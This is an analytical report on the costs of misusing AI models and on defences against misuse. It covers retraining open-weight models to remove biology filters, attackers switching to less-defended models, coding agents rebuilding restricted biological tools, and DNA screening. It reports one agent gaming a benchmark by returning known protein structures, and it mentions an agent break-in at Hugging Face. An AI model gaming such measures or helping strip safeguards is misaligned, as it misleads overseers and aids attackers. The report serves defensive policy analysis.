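| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to biology questions | Up to about 300 million tokens | About $50 |
| Wei and colleagues | Genomes, 7 billion parameters | Prediction of one viral species, learned from close relatives | 50 steps | About $3 |
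| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion parameters | Prediction of viral proteins, to the level of an unfiltered model | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |

Step counts are a poor way to compare the two studies, because each step in the protein study covered eight times as many tokens as a step in *Deep Ignorance*. Measured in tokens, the protein filter took more retraining to undo than the language filter, even though the protein filter has the worse reputation. Tokens are not strictly comparable either, because a token in a protein model is a single amino acid. The studies also used different tests of success.

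The genome model most likely recovered quickly because related viruses resemble one another. A model that learns the sequences of several species in a genus has learned most of what it needs to predict another. Facts in scientific papers are less predictable. A model cannot infer the result of one experiment from the result of another, so it has to learn each fact from the retraining data. The weak transfer between genera supports this explanation. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering out some viral families did little damage to predictions about the others, which suggests that the models did not generalise readily from one family to another.

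Wei and colleagues also used a less demanding standard in that test. Their model only had to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA, whereas Maiwald and colleagues required theirs to match a model trained on viral proteins from the start.

All three filters fall far short of the standard that Henderson and colleagues proposed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the retraining used. Filtering makes a published model less convenient for an attacker, but starting from that model still saves him more than 99.9 per cent of the work of training one from scratch.

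### Costs that remain outside the weights

Estimates of $50 or $80 cover only the computing. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a suitable dataset for a language model may not be readily available, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune one of these models. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of papers that other researchers had already assembled. Someone who had to assemble and clean one himself might spend weeks on it and would need to know enough biology to choose the right papers. For a novice, that could be a much greater obstacle than the cost of computing.

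Only one person has to retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, because they can then post the new weights for others to download. People share jailbreaks too, but a provider can block a jailbreak once it notices it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies on other people's computers. Websites that host models can take a retrained version down, which makes it harder to find but does not delete existing copies. A safeguard in the weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, even if most attackers could not remove it themselves.

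Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique that might let developers release a model while keeping control of its most dangerous knowledge. During training, the developer confines that knowledge to a small part of the network, then removes that part before release. The public gets the reduced model, and vetted scientists can use the complete one on the developer's servers. This would avoid training two models from scratch, but an attacker could still try to retrain the public version.

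Restricting the data might make that retraining harder. Maiwald and colleagues find their results encouraging here, because their models needed proteins from a particular viral family to predict that family well. An attacker who could not get those sequences would have trouble replacing them with others. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so new restrictions would mainly protect data that laboratories have yet to publish.

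## Do higher costs reduce harm, or do attackers go elsewhere?

An extortionist who finds one model too costly to misuse can switch to a less defended model or a different tool. This is called displacement. If switching cost nothing, attackers would always use the lowest-cost route that can do the job. A safeguard on that route would then raise their costs by at most the difference between the route's original cost and that of the next-lowest one, however expensive the safeguard was to build.

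### The cheapest adequate model

Suppose an attacker can choose among three models. Model A is hosted and well defended, and misusing it costs $5,000 in labour, accounts and computing. Model B is also hosted, but its developer has spent less on safeguards, and misusing it costs $700. Model C is an open-weight model that is too weak for the task, though anyone can remove its refusals for $80. The table shows these invented prices through three changes.

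| | At first | A's developer improves its safeguards | B's developer does the same | A stronger version of C comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Model B | $700 | $700 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Model C | Too weak | Too weak | Too weak | $80 |
| The attacker pays | $700 | $700 | $10,000 | $80 |

The improvement to A achieves nothing by itself, because the attacker was never going to use A, but it makes the later improvement to B worth more. If A still cost $5,000, the attacker would have moved there, and B's new safeguards would have added $4,300 instead of $9,300. Attackers therefore pay only what it costs to misuse the capable model with the weakest defences, and FAR.AI's figures suggest that real costs differ between developers by at least this much. If a strong open-weight model is then released, it undoes both companies' work.

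Switching to a weaker model usually lowers an attacker's chance of success without eliminating it, though. Suppose an extortionist hopes for $20,000 and has no costs besides the model. If a strong model gives him a 5 per cent chance and costs $700 to misuse, he can expect to gain $300. If a weaker model gives him a 3 per cent chance and costs $80, he can expect to gain $520, so he chooses the weaker one and succeeds less often. If the weaker model gives him only a 0.3 per cent chance, he can expect to extort just $60, so it isn't worth the $80. Displacement can therefore leave the public somewhat safer even when every attacker switches, and how much safer depends on how good the substitutes are.

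### How good are the substitutes?

An attacker who switches models needs one that is capable and does not refuse to help. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, reports how often 52 models from ten developers refused to answer biology questions. Specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions, including 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Refusal rates on those 398 ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

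Of the 398 questions, 149 concern dual-use research that vetted scientists may need. The other 249 are so dangerous that SecureBio thinks models should refuse to answer them for anyone. A model that refused fewer than half of the 398 must have answered at least 50 of these 249, even if it refused none of the other 149.

The cautious models were still helpful with harmless questions. Almost every model answered almost all of them, and the lowest score was 75 per cent. Developers of permissive hosted models could probably make them refuse much more without annoying many biologists. This would help less for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals.

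BioTIER counts refusals but does not yet test jailbreaks or grade the quality of the answers. Many of the permissive models were old or small, and a poisoner might get nothing useful from them. The ranking also changes quickly. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less. An attacker's easiest route can therefore change without anyone releasing a new model.

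Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in ability by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general index was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. The models' own safeguards hardly hindered the testers. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run.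 At list prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

Newer figures do not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not prove the gap has widened. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, compared GLM-5.2's overall ability to GPT-5.2's, a closed model about six months older.

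All these estimates come from standard tests with simple software around the model. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, points out that people use models with much more elaborate tools, so the gap in practice may differ. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber.

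A safeguard on the best model may therefore keep a new capability from most attackers for about half a year. If open models can already do the task, as they can with flirtatious messages, the safeguard does not stop anyone willing to switch to one.

In biology, half a year could currently make a real difference. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial described earlier and found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than the ones the novices used. A novice who has to use an older model may therefore be given wrong advice. But open models will presumably match the accuracy of the 2026 models before long.

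### Agents that rebuild restricted tools

An attacker who can't get a restricted AI tool may be able to have a substitute built instead of finding one. Some developers of biological AI tools keep the code and weights private, partly to prevent misuse. Rebuilding such a tool used to require a team of specialists. For instance, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, a project to retrain the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 from scratch. AI agents that write and run code can now do some of this work.

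*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, Centre for the Governance of AI, April 2026) describes a small trial. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to restore part of the capability that Evo 2's developers had filtered out. It took her a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. Black, an expert, had previously needed several weeks for similar work, but other researchers had not yet published some code that was available by the time of Lukosiute's trial.

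The trial had one participant, and the improvement on viruses held back for testing was not statistically significant. The researchers also think the altered model adds little danger, because better models are already public. Still, the trial illustrates how attackers can substitute money for skill. The computing was not especially cheap, but the agent supplied most of the expertise.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (26 October 2026) introduces a larger experiment it ran with SecureBio. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the training data for three tools, either the abstract or the full text of each tool's paper, and 12 hours on one processor. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

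All four agents came within about 2 per cent of the original score for a closed-source tool that designs molecules, at an average of $13 per attempt. For ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent of the original score with the full paper and the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 92.0 per cent, at about $19 per attempt. No agent clearly rebuilt the tested function of RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the tools. One scored highly only because it returned known protein structures instead of generating new ones. The original training code did not succeed within 12 hours either, so the task may have been impossible in the time allowed.

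Publishing less about a tool gave it little protection. With only the abstract, the agents still averaged 84.5 per cent on ProteinMPNN, compared with 92.2 per cent with the full paper, and they did no worse on the molecular design tool. In a small case of displacement, Claude Fable 5 refused the work, so the researchers used other models, which did it.

An agent can score well on one measure without reproducing a tool. The score for the molecular design tool counted only how many proposed molecules were chemically valid, not how many would do what a designer wanted. The agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. An automated judge found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts to reproduce it, but in only 3 of 24 attempts to reproduce the closed-source tool.

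The researchers also supplied the training data, which a real attacker would have to find. Righetti and colleagues think data may be the main obstacle to building dangerous tools. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2 might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware, whereas the protein structures in its training data took decades and about $12 billion to collect. If they are right, restricting new data about dangerous viruses could delay attackers longer than restricting the tools.

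Building restrictions into the tools themselves does not seem to solve the problem. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found software barriers of this kind ineffective against today's AI agents. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, concludes that rules which mainly restrict access to individual tools could become less effective as agents improve.

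### What delay is worth

If attackers will get a capability anyway, part of a safeguard's benefit is that it delays them. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, makes the best-known case for using that time well. Her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects to treating advanced AI like nuclear material, which governments try to keep in a few hands. Once one company has reached a level of ability, the cost of reaching it falls and more people can afford to. Stopping all of them would take increasingly intrusive control over computers and research.

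Toner proposes that society instead use an "adaptation buffer" to prepare. This is the period between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point when that capability is widely available. Safeguards on hosted models are compatible with this argument because they lengthen the buffer. Toner's objection applies to a policy with no plan for what happens when the buffer ends.

A little arithmetic shows when a delay reduces harm. Suppose the capability reaches attackers *L* months after the first model has it. Defenders start work after *s* months and need *D* months to finish. The public is then exposed for

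max(0, *s* + *D* − *L*)

months. If the lag is six months and the defence takes ten, defenders who begin on the first day cut the exposure from ten months to four. If they begin only when an open-weight model with the same ability appears, *s* is also six and the exposure is ten months, as it would have been with no lag at all. The attacks come later, but there are just as many of them.

AISI applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks, and describes the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. This suits software well, because once a company finds and fixes a flaw during that time, attackers can't exploit it there, whichever model they later use. The time is wasted if defenders can't get the restricted models, if nobody installs the fixes, or if the equipment is too old to fix.

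Many defences against biological attack take much longer than six months. A law on DNA orders has to get through a legislature, and a vaccine needs trials and factories. Work on these defences has to start before the model that makes them urgent exists, so *s* in the formula is negative. The buffer for sexual images made without consent ended years ago.

### Defences outside the model

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe what preparation might involve in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Their measures aim to avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For example, the threat of prison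 may deter a criminal from attacking a hospital with ransomware, patched software may block the attack, and good backups let the hospital recover without paying.

These measures work regardless of which model the attacker uses. In the example at the start of the section, patching lowers the attacker's chance of success with models A, B and C, so he gains nothing by switching between them. In their essay on phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor also place most of the defence outside the model. But attackers can still switch victims. If banks patch their systems and clinics do not, some criminals will move to the clinics.

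Biological attacks offer more places to intervene because the attacker has to make something physical. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's work on AI and biotechnology, describes a four-part strategy: limiting access to dangerous information, keeping the necessary DNA and RNA from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly enough, and being likely enough to identify the culprit, to deter attacks. Only the first part depends mainly on AI developers.

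Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four screening programs that had recently been updated to detect such redesigns. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), which exceeds the standard in the American screening framework. The other two improved after an upgrade. The paper still recommends other approaches to screening, because the design tools will keep improving.

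Screening can also displace attackers, since a buyer turned away by one company can go to another that does not screen. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to make screening mandatory. They expect such physical checkpoints to hold up better than refusals or filtered training data, because a coding agent cannot easily get around them.

Some governments are using the time to work on defences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. It is too new to have shown results.

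### Do attackers actually switch?

Criminologists have studied for decades whether crime prevention sends offenders elsewhere, which they call displacement. Car theft is a standard example. In the early 1960s West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, and thefts fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention measures in 2009 and found displacement in only about a quarter of their observations. About as often, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover.

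Evidence from car theft may be a poor guide to AI misuse, because downloading another model is easier than finding another car. Direct evidence about models is scarce, partly because a provider that closes an account cannot see where the user goes next.

In the clearest case of switching, the victim of an attack changed models. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, so it could switch more easily than most organisations, but an equally skilled attacker could have done the same.

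*Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for weapons engineering as well as propaganda. People who already use five companies' chatbots have little to learn when they switch from one to another. The newspaper does not report whether the militants used several chatbots because some had refused their requests.

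In several of Anthropic's cases, however, attackers kept trying to use Claude instead of going elsewhere. The propagandist in Bangladesh kept changing Claude accounts, and the French-speaking activist relied on stolen keys. Either could have downloaded an open-weight model. They apparently thought Claude was worth the extra trouble, because it was better at the work or they were used to it, so Anthropic's controls did make misuse harder for them. But these cases are a biased sample, since Anthropic can observe the people who kept coming back much more easily than those who left.

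Switching models also takes work and money. The attacker has to find out which models are good enough for his task, and the strongest open ones need far more memory than a laptop has. If he rents computers, he leaves a record of payment and deals with another company that may have rules about misuse. An operation built around one model, like the dating-app studio's, may have to rewrite its instructions and test them again. If all this costs $500, moving to the improved model C in the table costs $580 instead of $80. The extra $500 would hardly matter to a fraud ring, but it could stop someone whose scheme would bring in only a few hundred dollars.

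Impatient people, like the teenage bully mentioned earlier, may give up after the first refusal. A novice poisoner may persist, but a worse substitute is likely to hinder him more than it would a trained chemist. Skilled attackers can test a substitute and correct its mistakes, so they lose the least by switching.
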